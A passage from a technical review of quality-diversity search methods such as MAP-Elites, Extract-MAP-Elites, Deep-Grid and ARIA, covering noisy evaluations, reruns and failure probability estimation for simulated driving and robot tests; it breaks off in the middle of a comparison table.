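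The tester can instead make one entry for each type of failure. The scenario then appears at 3 metres per second with a rate of 20% and at 12 with a rate of 10%. This keeps the most information, but an erratic scenario can fill many cells, as it does in an ordinary archive, so the number of entries no longer equals the number of scenarios. Every entry therefore needs a label that identifies its scenario. The search should also use that label to pick scenarios to mutate, since otherwise the erratic ones would get extra mutations. Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as a type. Treating each cell as a type is simple, but it would split impacts that vary between 9.9 and 10.1 metres per second into two types.

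Recording the descriptor given failure is enough unless a scenario's failures look different from one another, in which case separate entries are worth the extra bookkeeping.

### How likely the scenario is to arise

A scenario's failure probability is conditional on the scenario happening at all. Let a(s) be the probability that scenario s arises in one trip and p(s) the probability that the agent fails in it. The overall probability of failure is

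Σ a(s) · p(s), summed over all scenarios.

For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van once in 1,000 trips, and the car might hit the pedestrian in 1% of these cases, or once in 100,000 trips. A truck in the wrong lane might come towards the car once in ten million trips and cause a collision 90% of the time, or about once in 11 million trips. The pedestrian scenario causes about 110 times as many collisions, even though its failure rate is far lower.

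Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A scenario that arises once in a million miles and ends in a crash 1% of the time would, by itself, cause an average of one crash per 100 million miles, enough to outweigh that benefit.

Uesato and colleagues separated a(s) from p(s) in experiments with a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid robot. The scenario was the shape of the track for the car and the starting pose for the robot, and a failure was hitting a wall or falling over. With randomly drawn poses, the median of five humanoid agents failed once in 110,000 runs, so a long test could easily end without any failure. They therefore trained a model to predict p(s) using runs of earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often. They then drew 10,000 poses at a time and ran the one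 with the highest predicted probability of failure. This reduced the median number of runs needed to find a failure to 33.

These selected runs exaggerate the overall risk unless the tester corrects for the selection. With importance sampling, the tester chooses scenario s with probability r(s) and gives each failure a weight of a(s)/r(s). The average then gives the right failure probability in the long run, as long as r(s) is above zero wherever a failure is possible. The choice of r(s) affects only how fast the estimate settles. Its variance depends on

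Σ a(s)² · p(s) / r(s),

which is smallest when r(s) is proportional to a(s) · √p(s). Because of the square root, a scenario that fails 1% of the time should get a tenth as many runs as an equally common one that always fails, rather than a hundredth. Concentrating on the most reliable failures is therefore a poor way to measure overall risk.

With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid runs to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random sampling. The reduction depends on earlier agents failing in similar ways. If the model underestimates the probability of some kind of failure, an estimate from a limited number of runs will often be too low.

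An ordinary MAP-Elites archive can't provide such an estimate. Mutation concentrates the search around earlier failures, and the algorithm does not record the r(s) needed for the weights. If 30% of simulated runs fail, that figure describes the search rather than the risk on the road. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, likewise warn that probabilities can be misleading when a tester speeds up the search for rare failures.

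*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The likelihoods come from a model of disturbances, which testers build from data or expert knowledge. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes how a search can use these likelihoods directly. The search minimizes an ordinary cost function until it finds a failure, then scores each failing run by its probability, which favors more likely failures. In a quality-diversity archive, the same rule would keep the most likely failure of each kind.

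Recording only the most likely failure still leaves out the others, so *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) tries to estimate the whole distribution over failures, which also gives their relative frequencies. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model to the results of previous simulations and use it to choose the next ones. They use the same search to look for failures, the most likely failure and the overall failure probability. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, is announced for November 2026. The publisher's description lists both falsification, the search for a failure, and failure probability estimation among its methods.

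### Discarding rare failures or keeping them

Engineers have good practical reasons to discard failures that do not recur. A collision that will not happen again is hard to debug, and a repair is hard to check. If a scenario fails in 1% of runs and the repair has no effect, an engineer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another failure. The simulator may also have caused the failure through thread timing that has no counterpart on the road. With a limited budget, fixing a failure that happens in 90% of runs is usually a better use of time than fixing a rare one.

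The argument for keeping rarely failing scenarios is that together they can cause most of the failures. In the earlier example, 1,000 scenarios fail 5% of the time and ten fail 90% of the time. If all of them arise equally often in traffic, the 1,000 cause 85% of the failures. A tester who requires one recurrence keeps an average of only 2.5 of the 1,000, so the filtered list is easier to work with but leaves out most of the risk. The 1,000 may share a few causes, though, in which case the remaining 2.5 could be enough to find some of those causes.

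What to record about an intermittent failure depends largely on whether the randomness behind it also exists outside the simulator. If the car hits only pedestrians who hesitate, and real pedestrians hesitate, the failure should stay in the archive with its estimated rate. A failure that occurs only when the simulator's threads run in an unusual order belongs in a bug report about the simulator. Late messages between a driving system's modules are harder to classify, because they can also occur in a real car, though probably at a different rate.

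A tester can keep a rare failure and still distinguish it from a frequent one by recording the counts, such as 3 failures in 300 runs, with a confidence interval. The tester can also set a lower minimum failure rate for severe impacts than for scrapes. If a(s) is known, the tester can rank failures by expected harm, which is a(s) · p(s) multiplied by the severity of failing runs. If a(s) is unknown, the tester can still report p(s), as long as the report makes clear that it is not a rate per trip.

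Sometimes the tester can also turn a rare failure into a reproducible one. Suppose the pedestrian hesitates in 1% of runs and the car hits the pedestrian in exactly those runs. If the tester adds the hesitation to the scenario's parameters, the new scenario fails every time but arises only a hundredth as often as the original. The product a(s) · p(s) stays the same, and the engineer can now reproduce the failure to debug it. This works only if the tester can find and control the cause, which is often impossible when the cause is thread timing.

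## Benchmark experiments: rerunning entries during the search

Running each entry more than once can correct for lucky and misfiled entries, but each rerun uses a simulation that could have tested a new candidate. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide simulations between new candidates and archived entries, and have compared them on mathematical test functions and simulated robots. In the robot benchmarks, the archive holds controllers rather than scenarios, so high fitness means the robot does its task well.

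### How the experiments score an archive

Storing lucky values also inflates an algorithm's QD-score, so experimenters can't compare algorithms by the archives they return. Flageat, Huber and colleagues call the returned archive the illusory archive. To score it, experimenters build a corrected archive. They rerun every entry many times and place it in an empty grid according to its rerun results. If two entries now belong in the same cell, only the better one stays.

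The number of reruns varies between studies. *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling* (Justesen, Risi and Mouret, 2019) used exact values where a formula gave them and 100 reruns per elite elsewhere. Flageat and Cully (2020) used 50 reruns in their work on deep grids. Later experiments take the median of 512 reruns.

Suppose a search for car failures returns four entries, all with a closest distance below half a metre, and the tester reruns them.

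| Entry | Recorded speed (m/s) | Recorded severity | Median speed in reruns (m/s) | Median severity in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 | 86 | 8.1 | 60 |
| B | 9.4 | 72 | 8.6 | 64 |
| C | 5.5 | 55 | 5.4 | 52 |
| D | 12.2 | 80 | 4.7 | 41 |

The illusory archive has four filled cells and a QD-score of 86 + 72 + 55 + 80 = 293. After the reruns, A and B both belong in the cell for 8 to 9 metres per second, and B stays because its severity is higher. D moves to the empty cell for 4 to 5 metres per second. The corrected archive therefore has three entries and a corrected QD-score of 64 + 52 + 41 = 157. The loss is the share of the claimed score that disappeared:

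(293 − 157) / 293 = 46%.

The loss measures how far a user can trust the numbers recorded in the archive, while the corrected QD-score measures how good the archived entries are. An algorithm can have a small loss and still be of little use, for example if it returns a few mediocre entries and records accurate numbers for them.

The corrected archive's size may not reflect all of the misfiling. In the example, D counts towards the three filled cells even though its original position was badly wrong. Flageat and Cully therefore also counted the cells whose contents still belonged there after the reruns. Only A and C were originally in the right cell.

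Fitness is negative in some benchmarks, such as a robot arm task where fitness is minus the variance of the joint angles. Adding up negative values would penalize an algorithm for filling a new cell. Justesen and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each task's fitness from a fixed range, for example −250 to 0, before summing.

Experimenters can calculate a reproducibility score from the same reruns, but they need to read it alongside the QD-score. Flageat, Huber and colleagues point out that a robot that stands still can be more reproducible than any moving robot.

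The corrected archive is itself an estimate. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, an average of 50 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14σ, and a median of 512 runs about 0.055σ. In a two-dimensional grid with cells one σ wide, the misfiling formula from the theory section gives a misfiling rate of about 21% with 50 reruns and 9% with 512. Most of the misfiled entries land just over a cell border, but these rates are why a fine grid needs so many reruns even for scoring.

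### Making the budgets equal

Quality-diversity algorithms usually process a batch of candidates in each pass through the loop, called a generation. An algorithm that runs each candidate 32 times does 32 times as much simulation per generation as plain MAP-Elites if both use the same batch size.

In the 2020 experiments, all algorithms had the same total number of runs. Flageat and Cully's 2023 comparison instead fixed the number of runs per generation, because graphics processors can now simulate thousands of robots in parallel. With 1,024 runs per generation, MAP-Elites can try 1,024 candidates once each, while an algorithm that runs each candidate 32 times can try 32. If all the runs in a generation happen in parallel, a generation takes roughly the same time with either algorithm.

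The total number of runs does not measure how long an algorithm takes when some runs have to wait for the results of others. A fixed budget per generation shows these delays more clearly, although it favors methods that work in large batches. Waiting matters less to a tester with a single slow simulator.

The budget does not include the reruns used for scoring. Rebuilding a full archive of 1,024 entries with 512 reruns each takes 524,288 runs, the same number that the search uses in 512 generations at a budget of 1,024 runs per generation.

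### A fixed number of runs per candidate

The simplest method, fixed sampling, runs each candidate N times, averages its fitness and descriptor, and enters the candidate in the archive with those averages. The rest of MAP-Elites stays the same.

In the earlier example of 100 equally good scenarios in one cell, running each scenario once overrated the winner by about 20 severity points. Running each one 32 times divides the error in its average by √32, or about 5.7, so the winner is overrated by about 3.5 points. However, this takes 3,200 runs instead of 100, and most of them go to candidates that do not stay in the archive.

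Fixed sampling also lets some lucky results stay in the archive, because the algorithm never rechecks an entry after adding it. Justesen and colleagues warn that, over a long search, fixed sampling still overestimates fitness and favors unstable solutions. They saw this when they added noise to both fitness and descriptor in the Rastrigin function, a standard test with many local optima, which are points better than their neighbors but not the best overall. As the search went on, the corrected archives of the fixed-sampling algorithms became smaller and worse. A tester could stop before the decline begins, but detecting it requires many extra reruns.

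Running a candidate many times can also lead the search to discard a useful intermediate solution. A controller that succeeds only occasionally may be a small mutation away from one that succeeds every time. Flageat, Huber and colleagues report that fixed sampling tends to overlook such fragile solutions, and that this can hold back exploration.

### Adaptive sampling and drifting elites

Justesen and colleagues wanted to spend few runs on poor candidates and many on entries that stay in the archive. Their algorithm, adaptive sampling, makes a candidate earn its place by matching the elite's number of runs:

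1. Run the candidate once and find its cell from the average of its runs so far. If the cell is empty, the candidate goes in.
2. If the cell has an elite with a better average, the candidate normally loses. The algorithm then reruns the elite once and updates its average.
3. If the candidate has the better average but fewer runs than the elite, run it again and repeat the comparison.
4. If the candidate still has the better average after as many runs as the elite, it takes the elite's place.

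With a noisy descriptor, the candidate's average can move from one cell to another between runs. The algorithm then discards the candidate only if more than half its visits have been to the current cell, which Justesen and colleagues take as a sign that its position has settled.

For example, suppose an elite has an average severity of 70 over 12 runs, and a candidate has a true severity of 60 with a standard deviation of 8. The candidate has an 11% chance of scoring above 70 in its first run, which would be enough to replace the elite in plain MAP-Elites. Here, a lucky candidate rarely gets in because its average over 12 runs must also exceed 70. The chance of that is less than 1 in 100,000 if the elite's average stays the same.

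However, a good candidate with a true severity of 75 has a 27% chance of scoring below 70 in its first run, and the algorithm then discards it immediately if its cell is certain. The method controls false promotions more strictly than false rejections. The search may recover from a false rejection if mutation later produces a similar candidate.

Reruns can also show that an elite belongs in another cell. Justesen and colleagues call such entries drifting elites. The algorithm removes a drifting elite and makes it compete for a place in its new cell. Each cell stores its ten best solutions (the number stored is the cell's depth), so the second-best becomes the elite and the old cell isn't left empty. In their tests, a depth of ten worked better than one, and 100 worked no better than ten.

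Flageat and Cully later tested adaptive sampling with and without drifting. Without drifting, the archive was even worse than that of plain MAP-Elites, because sampling improved the fitness estimates but didn't correct the solutions' positions. A strong solution in the wrong cell therefore stayed there. Weaker solutions that belonged in the cell could no longer replace it through luck, which had been the only way to correct the error.

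The evidence in the original study is limited, since Justesen and colleagues repeated each Rastrigin experiment only three times. Their method had the highest corrected quality when only the fitness was noisy, but when the descriptor was noisy too, 100 runs per candidate seemed to work best. The descriptor noise was large relative to the cells. The grid had 5,000 cells on a square with sides of 15, so an average cell was about 0.21 wide, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. By the earlier formula, only about 40% of single runs would land in the right cell if the cells were square.

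They also ran an experiment on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot whose environment is random even without added noise. Running each candidate a fixed ten times worked best, and adaptive sampling came second. They ran the experiment only once, so this order could easily be due to chance.

The main drawback of adaptive sampling is that only part of the work can happen in parallel, because whether a candidate needs another run depends on the result of the previous one. Elites also get more runs every time a candidate fails to beat them, and each new candidate then has to match that higher number of runs. Justesen and colleagues left controlling this growth to future work.

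### Deep-Grid

Flageat and Cully's Deep-Grid avoids explicit reruns. Each cell stores up to 50 solutions, and similar solutions act as repeated samples of one another:

1. Choose a filled cell at random, with the same chance for each.
2. Choose a solution in that cell, with a probability proportional to its recorded fitness.
3. Mutate the solution and run the result once.
4. Add the result to the cell where it lands. If the cell is full, remove one of its solutions at random, whatever its fitness.

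The random removal limits how long a lucky entry survives. In a full cell of 50, each newcomer has a 1 in 50 chance of removing any particular entry, so an entry lasts 50 newcomers on average and has a 13% chance of surviving 100. In MAP-Elites, a lucky entry stays until a new solution scores higher.

Good solutions survive through their offspring. A solution that belongs in its cell tends to produce offspring that land there too, whereas the offspring of a solution placed in the wrong cell usually land elsewhere. Over many generations, the cell fills with relatives of solutions that belong in it. Higher fitness gives solutions and their relatives only a small advantage. If one entry has a recorded fitness of 86 and the other 49 have 60, the algorithm chooses the first 2.8% of the time, compared with 2% if all 50 were equally likely to be chosen. An overrated entry therefore can't dominate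 the search, but the pressure towards better solutions is also weaker.

The method needs no additional runs, but it assumes that neighboring solutions have similar fitness. This is often reasonable for a robot's gait, but less so for a pedestrian who steps out close to the last moment when the car could brake in time, because a tenth of a second can separate a safe stop from a collision.

In 2020, Flageat and Cully tested Deep-Grid on the Rastrigin function, a simulated eight-joint arm, and a six-legged robot. They allowed 20 million runs and 50 repetitions for the first two tasks, and five million runs and ten repetitions for the robot. After correction, fewer than 20% of plain MAP-Elites' elites were in the right cell, compared with about 80% for Deep-Grid. Deep-Grid also had the highest corrected quality on every task, though by a smaller margin. Adaptive sampling with drifting elites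 produced results similar to those from a fixed 50 runs per candidate, and reached them sooner.

The scoring in this experiment suited Deep-Grid. For each Deep-Grid cell, Flageat and Cully drew 50 solutions by the fitness rule and averaged their results. A cell therefore counted as correctly placed if its population belonged there on average, even if individual solutions did not. In failure search, however, the tester needs one scenario to give to an engineer. Flageat and Cully also showed archives made from the best individual in each cell and found high-performing solutions there, but the 20% figure is for populations.

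Later versions of the algorithm return the solution with the highest recorded fitness in each cell. This brings back some of the optimizer's curse, even if the search itself kept lucky values from taking over. If a cell holds 32 equally good solutions with one run each, the highest recorded fitness is on average 2.07 standard deviations too high, or about 17 points in the severity example.

### Archive-sampling

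Flageat and Cully introduced archive-sampling in 2023 as a simpler alternative to adaptive sampling that can run in parallel. In every generation, the algorithm takes all the entries out of the archive, runs each again, adds the new results to the old ones and files the entries together with the new candidates. An entry that survives for 50 generations has had at least 50 runs. If its average fitness falls or its average descriptor moves to another cell, the algorithm applies its ordinary filing rules.

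The method no longer has to select which elite to check, but the number of reruns grows with the size of the archive. If an archive has C cells and stores d solutions in each, a generation can require up to C · d reruns before the search tries anything new. With two solutions per cell, a 256-cell archive can require up to 512 reruns out of a 1,024-run budget, and a 1,024-cell archive can require up to 2,048, twice the budget.

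Flageat and Cully also proposed two related methods in 2023. Parallel-adaptive-sampling performs adaptive sampling's comparisons on whole batches of solutions. This reduces waiting but does not slow the growth in the number of runs a challenger must match. Deep-Grid-sampling combines deep cells with repeated runs.

### Extract-MAP-Elites

Extract-MAP-Elites, which Flageat, Huber and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets aside a fixed share of the budget for reruns, however large the archive is. They used 25%. A generation has these steps:

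1. Remove some entries from the archive at random. Entries ranked near the top of their cell have a higher chance of removal. The entries below them move up to fill the gaps.
2. Create new candidates by mutating copies of elites.
3. Run the removed entries and the new candidates together.
4. Add each result to the list of all results for that solution, and estimate its fitness and descriptor from the whole list.
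5. File every solution by the same rules, whether it is new or old.

Each cell stores eight solutions, but the final archive includes only the top one. The others are kept to replace it if it moves to another cell or its fitness estimate drops.

Removing the entry in the first step matters because a rerun can change the cell where it belongs. If the entry stayed in place during its rerun, the algorithm would need a separate rule for moving it. After removal, the entry competes like any new candidate, except that its estimate is based on more runs.

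Suppose an elite entered with a severity of 86 and the next solution in its cell has an estimate of 70. A rerun gives the elite 58, so its average falls to 72 and it returns to the top. A second rerun gives 61, the average falls to 68, and the other solution becomes the elite. Chance may have inflated that solution's estimate too, but it is now at the top of the cell, where the algorithm is more likely to choose it for a rerun.

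Of the 1,024 runs in each generation, 256 are reruns. This averages one rerun per cell per generation in a full archive of 256 cells, and one every four generations in a full archive of 1,024. The elite gets only some of its cell's reruns, because the solutions below it are also eligible, but the probability of removal falls exponentially with rank.

Large archives therefore get fewer reruns per entry, whereas archive-sampling would exceed the budget. The estimates also improve unevenly. An entry added in the last generation has had little time for reruns to correct a lucky result, so a finished archive presumably contains both well-tested elites and some with only a couple of runs. Reporting the number of runs for each entry would let users tell them apart.

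The following table summarizes the settings that Flageat, Huber and colleagues used for each method.

| Method | Runs before first filing | Later reruns | Solutions stored per cell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1 | None | 1 | Lucky entries stay |
| Fixed sampling | 32 | None | 1 | Few new candidates |
| Adaptive sampling | 1, then more as needed | An elite, when a candidate challenges it | 8 | Slow, with many reruns |
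| Deep-Grid | 1 | None | 32 | Needs similar neighbors |
| Archive-sampling | 2 | Every entry in every generation | 2 | Cost grows with the archive |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | 2 | 25% of each generation's budget | 8 | Recent entries have few runs |

### The 2023 comparison

Flageat and Cully compared the methods on four tasks, with ten repetitions of each experiment and budgets from 256 to 16,384 runs per generation. The tasks were the arm, the six-legged robot, a two-legged robot called Walker and a four-legged robot called Ant. Walker and Ant are each controlled by a small neural network.

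On Walker, random search beat MAP-Elites after correction. With only the illusory archives, the experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion. A benchmark without reruns would reward an algorithm for finding lucky values efficiently.

Fixed sampling gave accurate estimates but limited exploration. At 32 runs per candidate, a budget of 256 runs per generation allows only eight candidates, and a budget of 16,384 allows 512. Testing fewer candidates matters most when the search needs many small improvements to find a controller that works at all.

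Deep-Grid did well on three of the tasks, even though it spends all its runs on new candidates. On Ant, rerunning the archive worked best. Ant's descriptor is its final position, and small differences in its starting joints can affect the whole walk. A candidate that lands far from its parent's cell may be weak evidence of whether the parent belongs there, so Deep-Grid's indirect samples are less informative.

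The results favor archive-sampling when the budget is large enough to rerun every entry, and Deep-Grid when neighboring solutions behave alike and the noise is small relative to the cell size.

### The 2025 comparison

Flageat, Huber and colleagues then compared Extract-MAP-Elites with the older methods at a budget of 1,024 runs per generation, using ten random seeds. They split the arm task into two versions, one with noise only in the fitness and one with noise only in the descriptor. Most earlier studies had mixed these two problems.

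The arm's archive had 256 cells, and fitness rewarded similar angles in all eight joints. The six-legged robot had 24 control parameters and an archive of 1,024 cells, with artificial noise added to both fitness and final position. In Walker and Ant, the randomness came from the starting positions and speeds of the joints. Walker's archive had 256 cells based on how much each foot touched the ground, and Ant's had 1,024 based on its final position. Both controllers had about 300 parameters.

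Extract-MAP-Elites matched the best method on every task and beat all the others on Ant (p < 0.001). No older method was as consistent. Plain MAP-Elites was among the worst on every task. Fixed sampling did well with descriptor noise but poorly on Ant, where exploration is harder.

In the 2025 experiment, Deep-Grid remained strong when the descriptor noise was small, but had trouble on Ant and on the arm with a noisy descriptor. In the 2020 experiment, it came first on every task despite noise in the descriptor. The two experiments used different grids, budgets and depths, and the scoring probably contributed to the different results too. The 2020 experiment averaged a cell's population, whereas the 2025 one scored the single solution the algorithm returned.

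Adaptive sampling worked on the arm but not on the harder control tasks, because it spent too much of the budget on reruns. It also took several orders of magnitude longer to run than the other methods. Extract-MAP-Elites took no noticeable extra time.

Archive-sampling was among the best methods on the tasks where it could run, but at this budget it could not run on Ant or the six-legged robot. Extract-MAP-Elites therefore won on Ant without competing against archive-sampling, which had won there in 2023. The result shows that partial reruns work with a budget too small for archive-sampling, but it does not show which of the two methods would win on Ant with a larger budget.

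The two methods can be compared directly on the smaller archives. On Walker and on the arm with descriptor noise, the final elites of Extract-MAP-Elites had been run more times than those of archive-sampling (p < 0.001). Extract-MAP-Elites concentrated its reruns on the top of each cell, while archive-sampling also reran every reserve solution.

A second experiment tested whether reruns improve the results enough to justify trying fewer new controllers. Flageat, Huber and colleagues modified PGA-MAP-Elites, an algorithm that uses reinforcement learning to guide some of its mutations. The original version tried 128 new controllers per generation, while the modified version tried 96 and used the other 32 runs to retest archived ones. On three walking tasks, the modified version had a higher corrected QD-score (p < 0.005).

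Flageat, Huber and colleagues designed the winning method and also ran the comparison, so an independent test would be valuable. But they took the competing methods' settings from earlier work and repeated each experiment ten times. They left out ARIA, a method for making a finished archive more reproducible, because it needs about ten times as many runs as any of the others.

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses reruns in text generation. Its method searches for numerical inputs that steer a language model towards different kinds of computer programs and stories. The model can produce different text from the same input, so the method stores repeated results and periodically reruns elites, following Extract-MAP-Elites. Guo and colleagues report 46.4% more filled cells than an earlier quality-diversity method, but they compare two complete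 systems, so the figure does not measure the benefit of the reruns.

Their archive also stores each text with the input that produced it, and computes the descriptor from the text. A stored program keeps its length and structure even if the same input produces a different program next time. A user who wants the program can take it from the archive, but reproducibility still matters if the user wants the input to produce similar programs again. Failure search has a similar distinction between a recorded run and the scenario that produced it.

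### From robot controllers to failures

The benchmark results support two conclusions about failure search. First, correcting an entry's position is as important as correcting its fitness, since adaptive sampling failed without drifting elites. Second, using some runs to retest archived entries can produce a better archive than using all of them on new candidates.

The ranking of the methods is less likely to carry over to failure search. For the arm and the six-legged robot, experimenters added Gaussian noise to the measurements. The noise in the starting state of Walker and Ant is more realistic because it interacts with the controller. But outcomes in a failure search often fall into separate groups, and the median can then fail to reflect the collisions.

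The search budgets are also very different. At one minute per simulated drive, the 20 million runs of the 2020 arm experiment would take 38 years on a single simulator. A tester may have 10,000 runs, the number in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's comparison. Reserving 25% of them for reruns gives 2,500, an average of five per entry in an archive of 500. In five reruns, a scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of never failing, while one that fails 90% of the time almost always fails again. Five reruns can therefore separate rare failures from frequent ones, but they are far too few to estimate either rate precisely.

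Scoring such a search the way a benchmark does would take more runs than the search itself. Rerunning each of 500 entries 50 times would take 25,000 runs, and rerunning each 512 times would take 256,000. A tester can concentrate on the entries that someone will use, whereas a benchmark has to correct every entry because it compares whole algorithms.

The greatest difference is in the goal, because the correction can remove the intermittent failures a tester is looking for. The rare hard impact described earlier has a severity of 95 in 1% of runs and 10 in the rest. After one impact and two safe runs, its average severity is about 38, so a near miss that scores 40 every time replaces it if both belong in the same cell. This replacement corrects a lucky value by the benchmark's standard, but it also discards a collision that a tester would want to keep.

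This is easier to change in Extract-MAP-Elites than in plain MAP-Elites, because Extract-MAP-Elites keeps all of a scenario's results. Users can also replace its rule for ranking the solutions in a cell without changing the rest of the algorithm. A tester could therefore rank scenarios and assign them to cells using only their failing runs. The tester could also replace the rule for choosing which entries to rerun, and rerun severe failures with only one or two runs first, since their failure rates are the least certain.

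## Benchmark experiments: selecting for entries that repeat their behavior

Rerunning an entry shows where it belongs on average, but it does not make the entry's next run more predictable. Suppose two pedestrian scenarios both average a passing distance of 1.75 metres, with true severities of 61 and 60. The distance has a standard deviation of 50 centimetres in the more severe scenario and 5 centimetres in the other. With enough runs, fixed sampling keeps the more severe scenario, even though only 38% of its runs fall within its half-metre cell, compared with practically all runs of the discarded one.

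In *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023) object that averaging describes each solution better but does not search for solutions that behave more consistently.

A search can reduce descriptor variance only if some entries have less of it than others. In the noisy arm task that Grillotti and colleagues used, every measured hand position receives a Gaussian error of the same size, so all entries have the same descriptor variance. The search can still favor entries whose true hand position is closer to the middle of their cell, which makes them more likely to land in it.

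Accurate averages can even make entries less likely to repeat their behavior. On the arm task, fixed sampling found entries that were less likely to land in their own cells than those found by plain MAP-Elites. The arms with the highest fitness for a cell probably often lie near its edge, and accurate averages help the search find them.

### How ARIA changes an entry

Grillotti and colleagues' method, the Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm (ARIA), starts from a finished archive and alters the solutions in it. It gives each run a score for a target cell C with center c:

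- o = f, if the descriptor d lies in C
- o = f_min − ‖d − c‖, if d lies outside C

Here f is the run's fitness and f_min is the lowest possible fitness. Any run inside the cell therefore ranks above any run outside it. Runs inside the cell are ordered by fitness, and those outside by distance from the center.

Raising the average of this score also raises a guaranteed minimum for the chance of landing in the cell:

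P(d in C) ≥ (E[o] − f_min) / (f_max − f_min).

If fitness ranges from 0 to 100 and a solution's average score is 60, at least 60% of its runs land in the target cell and its expected fitness is at least 60.

ARIA raises the average with an evolution strategy, which estimates a direction of improvement by testing many neighbors of a solution. For a solution with parameters φ, one step works as follows:

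1. Draw a list of Gaussian random numbers ε for each of 2,048 samples, and use it to make two neighbors, φ + σε and φ − σε.
2. Run each neighbor once and rank all 4,096 by the score o.
3. Give each neighbor a weight u that rises with its rank.
4. Move φ in the direction (1/σ) Σ uε, where each neighbor counts with its own displacement.

A single lucky run has little influence because it is one of 4,096. The solution moves towards regions where many neighbors land in the cell and score well.

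ARIA uses these steps in two phases. In the improvement phase, it reruns each solution from the original archive, finds the cell that contains the solution's mean descriptor and optimizes the solution for that cell. In the completion phase, it picks an empty cell next to one it has already treated, copies the neighbor's solution and optimizes the copy for the empty cell. It repeats this until it has tried every cell. Some attempts fail because the cell is unreachable or the steps run out, so Grillotti and colleagues scored each result by where its mean descriptor actually fell.

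### What ARIA gained and what it cost

Grillotti and colleagues tested ARIA on the Ant, Walker and eight-joint arm tasks, using a grid of 32 by 32 cells for each. They repeated every experiment ten times and scored the archives by rerunning each solution 1,024 times.

ARIA started from a MAP-Elites archive, a PGA-MAP-Elites archive, or a single controller optimized only for fitness. The baselines were MAP-Elites and three methods that ran each candidate 32 times. The first of these used ordinary fixed sampling, the second subtracted a penalty for descriptor variance from the fitness, and the third kept up to 50 entries per cell with different trade-offs between fitness and variance.

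The table gives the median corrected QD-score, followed by the probability score. The probability score is the share of an entry's runs that land in its own cell, summed over all filled cells, so it cannot exceed 1,024.

| Method | Arm | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 506 / 319 | 118 / 13 | 67 / 20 |
| Fixed sampling | 534 / 254 | 307 / 33 | 169 / 124 |
| Fixed sampling with variance penalty | 538 / 259 | 283 / 61 | 186 / 175 |
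| Up to 50 entries per cell | 539 / 258 | 288 / 48 | 176 / 284 |
| ARIA from MAP-Elites | 722 / 653 | 766 / 454 | 81 / 562 |
| ARIA from PGA-MAP-Elites | not applicable | 679 / 414 | 181 / 634 |
| ARIA from one controller | 587 / 647 | 581 / 280 | 248 / 467 |

Grillotti and colleagues report that ARIA increases the number of filled cells in the corrected archive by at least 50%. Their other two figures, a 30% gain in QD-score and a 20% gain in reproducibility, compare the best ARIA variant on each task with the baselines. The smallest lead in reproducibility is on Walker, where the best variant's variance score is 21% higher than the best baseline's. This score is summed over cells and rises as descriptors become steadier.

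No single variant achieves all of these gains. On Walker, starting from one optimized controller gave the best QD-score, while starting from PGA-MAP-Elites gave the most reproducible archive. ARIA from MAP-Elites had far more consistent entries than fixed sampling but a much lower QD-score. Its starting archive had few good walkers, and ARIA prioritizes landing in the cell over fitness. When Grillotti and colleagues replaced this priority with a sum of the two terms, the probability score fell on all three tasks.

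The arm results show the effect of centering. Descriptor variance is the same for every arm entry, so the variance score depends mainly on how many cells are filled. ARIA from MAP-Elites had a variance score 48% higher than plain MAP-Elites and a probability score 105% higher. An average entry was therefore about 39% more likely to land in its cell, although the noise was just as large.

These gains took up to 430 million runs on the arm and Ant, where each cell went through a hundred steps of 4,096 runs, or 409,600 in total. Walker used 2,880 runs per step and up to 230 million overall. The baselines had the same total budgets, so the 30% and 20% figures compare methods given the same number of runs. The 50% figure compares ARIA with its starting archives, which had used at most two million runs. At one minute per simulated drive, treating a single cell with the arm settings would take 284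 days.

### Balancing fitness against consistency

ARIA changes solutions after the search, but a search can also prefer consistent ones from the beginning. Macé and colleagues measure inconsistency by the spread, the mean distance between the descriptors of all pairs of runs:

spread = mean of ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖ over all pairs i < j.

MAP-Elites Low-Spread runs each candidate several times and replaces an elite only if the candidate has higher fitness and lower spread. If three runs end at 4, 5 and 7 metres per second, the pairwise distances are 1, 3 and 2, so the spread is 2.

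The experiments compared MAP-Elites with its low-spread version on a four-legged robot that had to reach different positions and a two-legged one that had to run with different gaits. The controllers were deterministic, and only the robot's starting state varied. When representative controllers for the four-legged robot were run 30 times each, runs of the same MAP-Elites controller ended far apart and often changed course on the way. Controllers from the low-spread version repeated their behavior much more closely.

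The low-spread rule can block a large improvement over a tiny loss of consistency. A candidate with a severity of 90 could not replace an elite with a severity of 60 if its spread was even slightly higher. Flageat and colleagues therefore let the user state an exchange rate, in which a gain of δ_r in reproducibility makes up for a loss of δ_f in fitness. Their delta rule accepts a candidate in any of these cases:

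- Its fitness is higher by at least δ_f.
- Its fitness and reproducibility are both at least as high as the elite's.
- Its reproducibility is higher by at least δ_r, and its fitness is lower by no more than δ_f.

A simpler alternative ranks entries by a weighted sum, f + (δ_f/δ_r) · r, where r is the reproducibility, measured as the negative standard deviation. Flageat and colleagues add a tiny constant to both thresholds so that the formula works when they are zero.

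Suppose an elite has a severity of 60 and an impact speed with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres per second. The tester sets δ_f to 10 points and δ_r to 0.2 metres per second. The three rules give different results for these candidates.

| Candidate's severity | Standard deviation (m/s) | Low-spread rule | Delta rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
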